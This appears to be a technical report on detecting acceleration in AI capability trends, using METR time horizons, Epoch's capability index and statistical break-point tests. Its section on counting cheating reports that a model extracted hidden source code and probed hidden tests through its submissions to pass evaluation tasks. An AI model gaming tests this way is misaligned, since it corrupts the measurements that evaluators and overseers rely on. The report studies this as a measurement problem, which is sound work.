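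One check is to vary the human times and repeat the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026) did this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and hide some of the growth.

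METR's attempt to remove the noise from the task lengths suggests that Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon might be 25% to 40% shorter than the standard estimate, but it hardly changes the figures for models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that this correction is very uncertain. With its standard curve, the reduction is 36%, or 0.65 of a doubling, which is about two months of progress at the recent pace.

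The two results are compatible. An error in measuring the last one or two models barely changes the slope of a line fitted over several years, but detecting a recent change depends on those models.

### Running out of hard tasks

None of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder reported that only five take 16 hours or more. Solving one more of those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR therefore warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated in a February progress report.

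A ceiling can hide an acceleration completely. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. The next two models could reach 32 and 64 hours, or 100 and 1,000, and in either case METR could establish little more than "at least 16" for each with the same tasks. An analyst who entered all three as exactly 16 would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped. The calculation should treat these readings as lower bounds. If most of the recent readings are lower bounds, the series can no longer give a growth rate.

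Before that point, the results become sensitive to details that shouldn't matter much. METR edited Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved. This made its record strictly better, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% success at a longer task length, where there were hardly any tasks to correct it. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter length. The same edit did not substantially change the horizons of weaker models, which were further below the longest tasks in the set.

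Refitting the data with several reasonable curves shows how serious the problem has become. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from METR's alternative curves differed by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 of a doubling. The version that gave all models the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 also fell by only 6% when METR adjusted for noisy task lengths, compared with 36% for the standard version. Both results make it a good candidate for a monitor whose newest models are near the ceiling.

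The lasting remedy is to add harder tasks, but this brings back the problem of revision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Joining these results to the January series requires models with scores on both sets of tasks.

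### Deciding how to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The model's measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

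| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Doubling time since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No growth |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.8 months |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | 1 month or less |

The last column starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, about four and a half months earlier. The lowest and highest horizons are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at 89 days per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

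METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which treats the model as if it couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success treats the model as if it could have. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

A monitor needs to choose its rule for scoring cheating in advance, apply it to every model, and also calculate the growth rate under the other rules. If only one rule produces an alarm, the cause may be a change in how often models cheat, and tracking the cheating rate separately would help to show this. More cheating can also hide an acceleration under the standard rule, which counts a cheating attempt as a failure even if the model could have solved the task without cheating.

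METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. Other benchmarks are a useful check, but the long-term trend is a poor one for monitoring, because an analyst who rejects readings for departing from the trend can't detect a real departure.

### Choosing benchmarks and training towards them

The capability index combines many benchmarks instead of using a single task set, so it depends on which ones are included. Ho and colleagues dropped a random share of their benchmarks, recalculated the growth rate, and repeated this 100 times. The median was 0.54 capability units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The top of that range is 1.5 times the bottom, so changing benchmarks between the old period and the new one could make growth appear to accelerate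 by that factor. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves changes the index, because it doubles the benchmark's weight.

New benchmarks aren't a random selection. According to METR's note, developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. If models start to improve at reasoning and developers respond with many reasoning tests, the index will give more weight to what the new models do best. Progress will then appear to speed up more than it would have on the old mix of benchmarks.

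AI companies can also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which is easiest when a computer can mark the answers. Naam argues that automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks over the messier work of real jobs. METR's November tests fit this concern. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of training towards benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading company had ever published its own model's score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which gave them 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. They fitted the index separately to each group and repeated the comparison with different anchor benchmarks.

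Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress, or two months. At 0.55 units a year, it is 0.22 years, or about two and a half months. At the faster pace since 2024, it is close to a sixth of a year.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor, and measured the gap in each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. A company may also train for a benchmark without reporting its score.

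The test also compared levels of capability, but anyone monitoring the trend needs to know whether the gap is growing. A constant gap of 0.12 would leave the growth rate unchanged. If the gap opened from 0 to 0.12 within one year, capability on the reported benchmarks would rise by 0.67 units instead of 0.55, and growth would falsely appear to have accelerated by a factor of 1.22. Calculating an index for each group and tracking the gap over time would reveal this.

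METR can make a similar comparison because about 15% of its tasks are public. Leaving those out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7.2. With all tasks included, Opus 4.6's horizon was about double that of a model two months older. If the older model's horizon stayed at about 6 hours without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's would be only 1.2 times as long.

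Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of research engineering tasks, and METR suspects this difference only shows how much a few tasks can matter. The check can therefore flag a suspicious reading without proving that a company trained for the test.

### Record-setters and release dates

Tracking only the record-setting models also introduces some bias. When several models are equally capable, the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record, so releasing more models tends to raise the record even if none is more capable. The ECI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a typical error of about 1.4 points. If errors are independent, the best of two equally capable models will score 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of ten 2.2 points too high. Going from two such models to ten within a year would add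 1.4 points to the frontier, or a tenth of a normal year's growth, with no real progress.

An analyst can measure this bias by simulating steady progress with the actual number of releases. Repeating the calculation with every model close to the record also helps, since METR's note warns against reading much into whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Release dates can cause larger errors. Suppose a company's capability grows by exactly 1 point a month, and it finishes models in months 3, 6 and 9. It releases the first and third immediately but holds the second back for two months of extra testing. Measured by release date, the frontier gains 3 points in five months and then another 3 in one month, so the pace seems to increase fivefold.

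If METR doesn't measure a model, progress can also appear to slow and then jump sharply. In the summer of 2026, METR's list of models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. After a jump, the first check is whether it only makes up for slow progress just before it. Where companies disclose when they finished training a model, an analyst can also repeat the calculation with those dates.

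The estimated acceleration also depends on whether internal models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepted that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Adding its unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, made that explanation untenable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives METR's interval for the higher figure as 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

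Internal models are valuable evidence because they reveal progress before the public sees it, but combining them with public models requires dating every model by the same event, such as completion or release. Suppose companies normally release a model four months after finishing it, and capability grows steadily at 14 ECI points a year, or 4.7 points every four months. If an analyst dated older models by release and the newest by completion, the gain over a year would appear to be 18.7 points instead of 14, and growth would falsely appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.33.

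### Capability has no natural unit

None of these checks tests the scale itself. A centimetre is the same length anywhere on a ruler, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as much of an improvement as going from 150 to 160. Test results can show which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the formula that turns scores into a measure of capability.

Ho and colleagues' data don't show which formula is right. Their S-shaped curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the data about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the curve and 0.868 for the line. Suppose a model family scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark at equal intervals. The S-shaped curve implies steady progress of 1 unit per interval, while the straight line implies slowing progress, with gains of 23, 15 and 7 points. Combining many overlapping benchmarks makes this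 difference smaller, but researchers still have to choose a formula.

Task length has the same problem, even though minutes are a familiar unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

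The next table illustrates this with a simple invented scale, where each doubling below 32 minutes adds a quarter of a unit of difficulty and each doubling above it adds a whole unit.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Doublings since the first reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Units of difficulty | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

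The same eight readings show growth that increases at every step when measured in minutes, steady growth when measured in doublings, and a sudden fourfold acceleration when measured in units of difficulty. Even with correct arithmetic, a monitor using doublings would raise no alarm, while one using difficulty would raise an alarm at the sixth reading.

A sharp change of pace is less dependent on the scale than this suggests. If y = g(x) converts an old scale x into a new one, the growth rate on the new scale is

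dy/dt = g′(x) · dx/dt.

Rescaling an index x with a smooth function g multiplies its growth rate by g′(x). Just before and just after a sudden change of pace, x is almost the same, so g′(x) is too, and it nearly cancels when one growth rate is divided by the other. Suppose an index rises by 1 point a month until it reaches 10, then by 2 points a month, so its growth rate doubles. If someone squares all the scores, the index rises from 25 to 100 in the five months before the change and from 100 to 400 in the five months after it. The gains are 75 and 300, a ratio of 4 instead of 2. With one month on each side, the gains are 19 and 44, and the ratio is 2.3.

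Short comparison periods therefore reduce the effect of the scale, but they contain fewer models and more noise. They also don't help if the scale has a sharp bend where the pace seems to change, as the invented difficulty scale does at 32 minutes. Repeating the test on several plausible scales can reveal such a bend. Gradual acceleration is more vulnerable to the objection, because smoothly stretching the scale can create or remove it.

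The best reply to the objection is that a monitor needs only a fixed scale on which past progress has followed a simple pattern and which therefore gives forecasts that can fail, even if that scale isn't the one true unit of capability. METR found that exponential growth fit the data better than linear or hyperbolic growth for models released from 2019 to early 2025. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that errors in the human times don't greatly affect the doubling time. Changing the scale also doesn't change the order of events. A model that reaches a 16-hour horizon six months before the forecast date is six months early whether the chart uses hours, doublings or difficulty.

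A forecast on METR's scale has already failed. A doubling time of 7 months implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months, but METR reports in a note that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. At the forecast pace, sixfold growth would have taken 18 months, so models reached that level about nine months early. A change of unit could not account for that lead, although measurement error could account for some of it.

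## Estimating the growth rate and testing for past changes

The quickest way to estimate a growth rate is to take two record-setting models and divide the gain in score by the time between them. In Epoch AI's ECI table of 1 September 2026, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scored 142.7 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150.0, a gain of 7.3 points in 233 days, or about 11 points a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts its score at 166. The frontier gained 16 points in the 392 days from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 15 a year. Another Epoch AI page from the same month gives Astra 167, which raises the rate to about 16. By this method, progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, depending on which Astra score is used.

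The speed-up disappears if the earlier period starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out three months before o1 and scored 136.6. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the frontier gained 13.4 points in 329 days, or nearly 15 points a year, the same as the later rate. Growth after o1 looks slow because o1 scored unusually high for its date.

### Fitting a line to all the records

A fitted line uses every record instead of two. If model i came out at time t_i with score y_i, the slope that minimizes the squared errors is

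b = Σ(t_i − t̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ(t_i − t̄)²,

where t̄ and ȳ are the average date and the average score. Applied to the 13 records from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026, the formula gives 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of about 0.6. Leaving out o1-mini lowers the slope only to 13.9.

Scores at the ends of the series affect the slope more than those in the middle, because the formula multiplies each score by its distance from the average date. A 3-point error in the score of Fable 5, the last record, would change the slope by 0.7 points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for the same error in the score of GPT-5 Pro, near the middle. The newest model therefore strongly affects the estimate, even though it has usually been tested on the fewest benchmarks.

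One early model, GPT-4, strongly affects the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI fits a separate line to ten records by non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and gets a slope of 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch that led the index for about a year, whereas the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. Its high score makes progress seem to stall over the following year. Reasoning models improved 2.2 times as fast as non-reasoning ones when GPT-4 is included, but only 1.3 times as fast when it is left out. Dropping GPT-4 isn't clearly right, because the remaining nine records all date from 2024 or later and can't be used to measure earlier progress.

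The estimated growth rate also depends on the edition of the table. GPT-5 has a fixed score of 150, but Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released 103 days later, scored 154.0 in an Epoch AI table with data to December 2025 and 153.1 in the September 2026 table. The growth rate between the two models is therefore 14 points a year in the older edition and 11 in the newer one. Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 164 when Lee compared it with Astra and 166 in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with it. That two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

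New benchmark results account for some of these revisions, and the switch to a Bayesian fit may account for others (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The revisions make the estimate from GPT-5 to Astra above less reliable, because the table of 1 September predates Astra and the estimate therefore combines two editions.

### Allowing the line to bend

To test for a past acceleration, an analyst can fit a line that changes slope once:

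y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

Here τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before τ, where the last term is zero, and b + c after it. The two parts meet at τ, so the line can bend there but not jump.

Epoch AI fitted this formula to ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025, which covered 149 models and 17 records. The researchers tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out the first and last tenth of the dates, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. This was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

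A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can choose not to bend. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for the extra freedom. Up to a constant,

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n,

where n is the number of records, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted values. The lower BIC wins. A straight line has two fitted values, a and b, and the bent line has four. With 17 records, each value adds ln 17, or 2.8, so the bend must improve the first term by at least 5.7 to be worth including.

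In Epoch AI's data, the bent line had a slightly lower BIC than the straight line, at 47.0 compared with 50.4. The AIC, a related criterion with a penalty of only 2 per fitted value, was also lower, at 43.6 compared with 48.8. These figures imply that the bend reduced the squared errors by about 42%. Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who considered both shapes equally likely beforehand would now favour the bend by 5.7 to 1. Someone who had thought steady growth three times as likely would favour the bend by about 2 to 1.

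Epoch AI also tested how much the result depended on particular records. It drew 17 records at random, with repeats allowed, refitted both lines, and repeated this 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the draws and the lower BIC in about 80%. A similar resampling of the underlying data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the interval for the slope ratio is too wide to tell whether the pace doubled.

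### Why searching for the best date makes tests too lenient

The Chow test, a standard test for a change in a trend, asks whether fitting the data separately before and after a given date reduces the errors by more than chance would. It uses the ratio

F = [(S0 − S1)/q] / [S1/(n − p)],

where S0 is the sum of squared errors without a break, S1 is the sum with one, q is the number of values the break adds and p is the total number of fitted values. The usual Chow test fits two unconnected lines, so q is 2 and p is 4. For Epoch AI's connected lines with the date fixed in advance, q is 1 and p is 3. The fall in squared errors then gives an F of about 10. If growth had been steady, a value that high would turn up less than 1% of the time.

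That percentage would be correct if the researchers had chosen April 2024 before looking at the data, but they chose it because it fitted best. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out that splitting a series can never increase the sum of squared errors. A search over many dates will therefore find whichever one best matches the random errors. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so 5,000 candidate dates amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but the ordinary cut-off is still too low.

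The econometrician Donald Andrews addressed this problem with the sup-F test, which compares the largest F from the search with the largest F that a search would find if nothing had changed. For a single coefficient and a search over the middle 70% of a large sample, the 5% cut-off is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. Epoch AI's F of 10 still passes, but by a much smaller margin than under the ordinary test. This comparison is rough because Andrews's cut-offs assume a large sample without a time trend. A safer method is to simulate thousands of steadily growing series with the same 17 dates and realistic errors, search each one for its best break, and count how often F reaches 10. The BIC may also be slightly lenient, because it penalizes the breakpoint like any other fitted value even though the breakpoint was found by searching.

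*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts. To find a break in the trend, it calculated the Chow F at every release date with at least three models on each side and chose the date with the largest value. For its measure, the compute multiplier, the break was in December 2025. To get an interval for the doubling time after the break, the paper resampled the data and chose the break date again each time, so that the interval included the uncertainty about when the change happened.

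A break test can also reject a straight line when the growth rate changed gradually rather than on a particular date. The climate paper proves that for certain smooth upward curves, such as a quadratic, the test will do so with near certainty once there are enough data. A positive result is therefore evidence against steady growth, but the analyst needs to compare the bent line with smooth curves before concluding that growth changed abruptly in April 2024. Epoch AI did not make that comparison in its bent-line analysis, but did in a larger study.

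### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In that study, from April 2026, Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted models it hadn't yet seen. The researchers used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the January 2026 task set
- a mathematics index built from the results on individual questions in several tests
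- an index built the same way from WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

The first section introduced five of the eight candidates, including the one with separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. The other three, which all curve upwards, were a power law, an exponential, and a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time. Because the researchers had already taken the logarithm of the horizon, the exponential means that the number of doublings itself grows exponentially.

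The researchers used expanding-window validation. They fitted each curve to the early AI models only, used it to predict the later ones, then added one observation, refitted the curve and repeated. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. They measured the typical error at several forecast horizons and chose six months as the main one before comparing the results. A much shorter horizon would hardly distinguish the curves, and a much longer one would leave few predictions to check.

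An analyst can try a small version of one such step with the September 2026 table. Suppose the analyst uses only the records up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and fits one line to the six reasoning records and another to all 11 frontier records since GPT-4. The first line has a slope of 14.1 points a year, and the second has a slope of 12.3.

| Next records | Actual ECI | Reasoning line | Single line |
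|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.6 | 150.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.2 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 | 152.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.3 | 154.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.5 |

For the four models within six months, the reasoning line is slightly more accurate than the single line, with a root mean square error of 1.4 points compared with 1.8, though the single line did better on the first model. After ten months, the single line is 4 points too low and the reasoning line is less than half a point off. The test is idealized because it uses revised scores that nobody had in August 2025.

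Across the full study, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, though for each measure several of the upward curves did almost as well. With separate lines, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

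Epoch AI tested how clearly the best curve outperformed the others by repeating the comparison with one observation removed at a time, or a tenth of the days in daily series. It counted any curve that beat the original best in at least 5% of the trials as one of the best performers. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The main findings held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that draws a line between records so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

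WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies had not aimed their recent training at tasks that allow few attempts and no tools. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the acceleration may be weaker elsewhere.

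The validation tested each prediction on models outside the fitting window, but the researchers already knew how 2024 and 2025 had turned out when they chose to separate reasoning models from the rest. More data from the same period can't fix this weakness, but models released after the study give a fairer test.

### The date and size of the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI's estimates agree that progress sped up but differ on when and by how much. Slopes in the table are in ECI points a year.

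| Measure and method | Slope before | Slope after | Factor | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI to December 2025, bent line | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| ECI to June 2026, separate lines | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 | First reasoning models, September 2024 |
| METR time horizon, bent line | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

The two ECI dates differ by five months largely because they come from different methods. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6. Fitting separate lines allows for a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. A bent line can't jump, so it must steepen earlier to reach the higher level. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points per year and the other line by 6.4, so if both are extended backwards, they meet 4.7/(14.2 − 6.4) =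 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A bent line would therefore date the change several months before the first reasoning model even if the change had begun with that model.

This also explains why the 90% interval for the breakpoint ends in August 2024, before o1-preview. The interval covers the uncertainty about where to place a bend, assuming there was a bend and no jump, so it can't rule out September. Any argument from this interval that reasoning models came too late to explain the acceleration depends on that assumption.

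The factors differ in size for several reasons. Epoch AI's bent-line analysis includes models from before GPT-4, which makes the early slope less dependent on that unusual model. The other ECI analysis begins with GPT-4 and gets a lower early slope, and therefore a larger factor. Ho and colleagues got a factor of 1.95 using an earlier version of the index.

Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, which further complicates METR's measure around 2024. On METR's older task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes, o1-preview 22 and o1 39, so the frontier crossed most of this range shortly before and during the supposed speed-up. But the range can't account for the whole acceleration, because from o1 to GPT-5, whose horizon of 137 minutes is well above it, the horizon doubled about every 4.2 months, still faster than the old 7 months.

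These differences affect the baseline of any alarm. Suppose an alarm goes off at twice the baseline pace. If the baseline is 6.4 points a year, the threshold is 12.8, and the current pace of 14.2 already exceeds it. If the baseline is 8.3, the threshold is 16.6, which the current pace doesn't reach. If the baseline is the pace since September 2024, the threshold is just over 28. A monitor started now should use this recent pace as its baseline, because it needs to detect the next change.

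### Testing the plateau forecast

The plateau forecast comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which in February 2026 fitted S-shaped curves to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. For the simplest one,

h = γ·σ(δ1·t + δ2),

the horizon h approaches a ceiling γ. Growth in minutes is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half the ceiling. The best fit put this point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

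That comparison gave the S-curve an advantage. The researchers measured squared errors in minutes, so a 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon counted about a thousand times as much as a 20% miss on a 5-minute one. They had chosen their curve to minimize this error, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, where equal percentage errors count equally. They also didn't test either curve on models left out of the fit. The researchers acknowledge both problems and present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, but they don't claim to have ruled out exponential growth.

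Later models have ruled out the simple S-curve. In June 2025, the frontier horizon was between o3's 91 minutes and Grok 4's 110 minutes, so a curve with its inflection point in that month has a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval extended down to 109 minutes. METR's revised task set raised GPT-5's horizon by about half, and the same increase would raise the ceiling to around 5 hours. METR then measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

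The paper's two-part model is harder to test. It uses one S-curve for the base model and another for reasoning. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast horizons stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off.

A slowdown should appear on a logarithmic scale before the plateau. For a single S-curve, the growth rate of ln h is δ1·(1 − σ), which is close to δ1 at the start and half of that at the inflection point. If both components were near or past their inflection points by mid-2026, the horizon's doubling time should have been getting longer, and the ECI, which rises roughly in line with ln h, should have been flattening. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the ECI rose by 12.5 points in ten months, or nearly 15 points a year.

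Between 9 June and the end of August 2026, no new model in Epoch AI's table beat Fable 5. By 1 September the record was nearly 3 points below the trend line, a gap that an analyst could have mistaken for the start of a plateau. Astra followed two days later with a score of 166. This was within Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for a new record on that date, which was calculated without Astra's data and ran from 162.0 to 170.8, with a central estimate of 165.3.

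Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had joined Astra at the top of the ECI. Hong (2026) later put two newer models at the top in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, although none of the six models she tested on real tasks met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update found continued exponential growth in some capabilities. There is no sign yet of the forecast plateau, but the forecasts diverged only in July, and a few months is too short a time to rule out a gradual slowdown.

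### Testing the claim of ever-faster growth

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes that AI progress may be superexponential, which it defines as a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that the acceleration is itself increasing. This definition is too broad for a monitor because ordinary exponential growth also meets it. If C = e^(kt), the third derivative is k³·e^(kt), which is always positive for growth. A test for a positive third derivative would therefore classify a constant doubling time as a "jolt".

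Orban recognises that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee that doubling times are getting shorter. A more direct test is whether capability curves upwards when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

He tested his detector on simulated data and leaves validation on real benchmarks to future work. With low noise, it found 95% of true jolts and raised false alarms in 5% of the series without one. With high noise, it found 85% and raised false alarms in 15%. If one series in ten contained a true jolt, the detector would find 8.5 jolts and raise 13.5 false alarms per 100 high-noise series, so only 39% of its alarms would be correct.

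Real frontier data are probably too sparse for this method. Estimating a third derivative from four evenly spaced readings means calculating y4 − 3y3 + 3y2 − y1. If each reading has an independent error of 1.4 ECI points, the result has an error of √20 × 1.4, or about 6 points, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace.

Comparing slopes is more informative. The six reasoning records up to GPT-5 give 14.1 points a year, and the eight from GPT-5 to Fable 5 give 16.7. The increase of 2.6 points a year has a standard error of about 2, so it could easily be chance. Epoch AI describes the whole period since September 2024 as linear. Several accelerating curves fit the 2024 data, but this public series doesn't show that the acceleration has continued since. However, the series doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview, whose score jumped.

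### Testing whether 2024 was a temporary gain

Some forecasters accept that progress accelerated in 2024 but expect the old pace to return. They argue that companies found a new way to improve models by training them to reason. This training used only a small share of their computing power at first, so they could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, increasing it further requires more chips, so these forecasters expect progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

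Such a slowdown wouldn't undo the earlier gains. Two years of growth at 14.2 points a year instead of 6.4 leave the frontier 15.6 points higher than it would have been at the old pace, a gain that would take nearly two and a half years at that pace. Viewed over a longer period, the faster growth would look like a level shift spread over two years.

The scores of 2026 models are weak evidence against an early slowdown. If growth had returned to 6.4 points a year on 9 June 2026, the trend would have reached 163.5 by 3 September, 2.5 points below Astra's score. But Fable 5.1's score changed by 2 points between editions of the table, so one model's score isn't enough to rule out a slowdown.

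Epoch AI's prediction range gives a rough idea of how long a change in pace would take to detect. If the pace had returned to its old level on 9 June, the trend would drop below the range in late November 2026. If the pace had doubled instead, the trend would rise above the range in mid-November. Either change would go undetected for more than five months, and then until the next record appeared.

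## Watching for a change as new models appear

Someone watching the frontier has to repeat the test for a change every time a model sets a record, and decide each time whether to raise an alert. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) calls methods for this kind of monitoring online, and methods that test a finished series once offline.

The more often a test is repeated, the more likely it is to produce at least one false alarm. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and is run whenever a new record appears, which has happened every seven weeks on average since September 2024. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30% after a year, or seven tests (1 − 0.95^7), and about 68% after three years. Consecutive tests share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with repeated testing.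 For a simple test of an average, repeated as equal batches of data arrive, the chance is about 19% after ten tests and 25% after twenty.

Because the tests overlap, a run of high readings is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting a two-piece line to its internal index, the AECI. thezvi notes that the estimate was at least 1.5 when Claude Opus 5.5 came out, then rose to 1.7 and later to METR's 1.9. The three estimates rest largely on the same older models, so they aren't three separate confirmations, and METR's interval is much wider than the differences between them.

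### Simulating a monitor

Ho and colleagues tested a monitor on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. In their example settings, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises by 0.35 units a year until the start of 2027, and then by some multiple of that. Each model's capability deviates randomly from the trend, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Thirty benchmarks get harder at the original pace throughout.

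Each simulated model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers keep only scores between 5% and 95%. They then fit the capability index to these scores without using the true capabilities. The detection rule has three steps:

- Fit a line with one breakpoint to the frontier models, letting the computer choose the date.
- Divide the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it.
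- Raise an alert if this slope ratio exceeds a set value.

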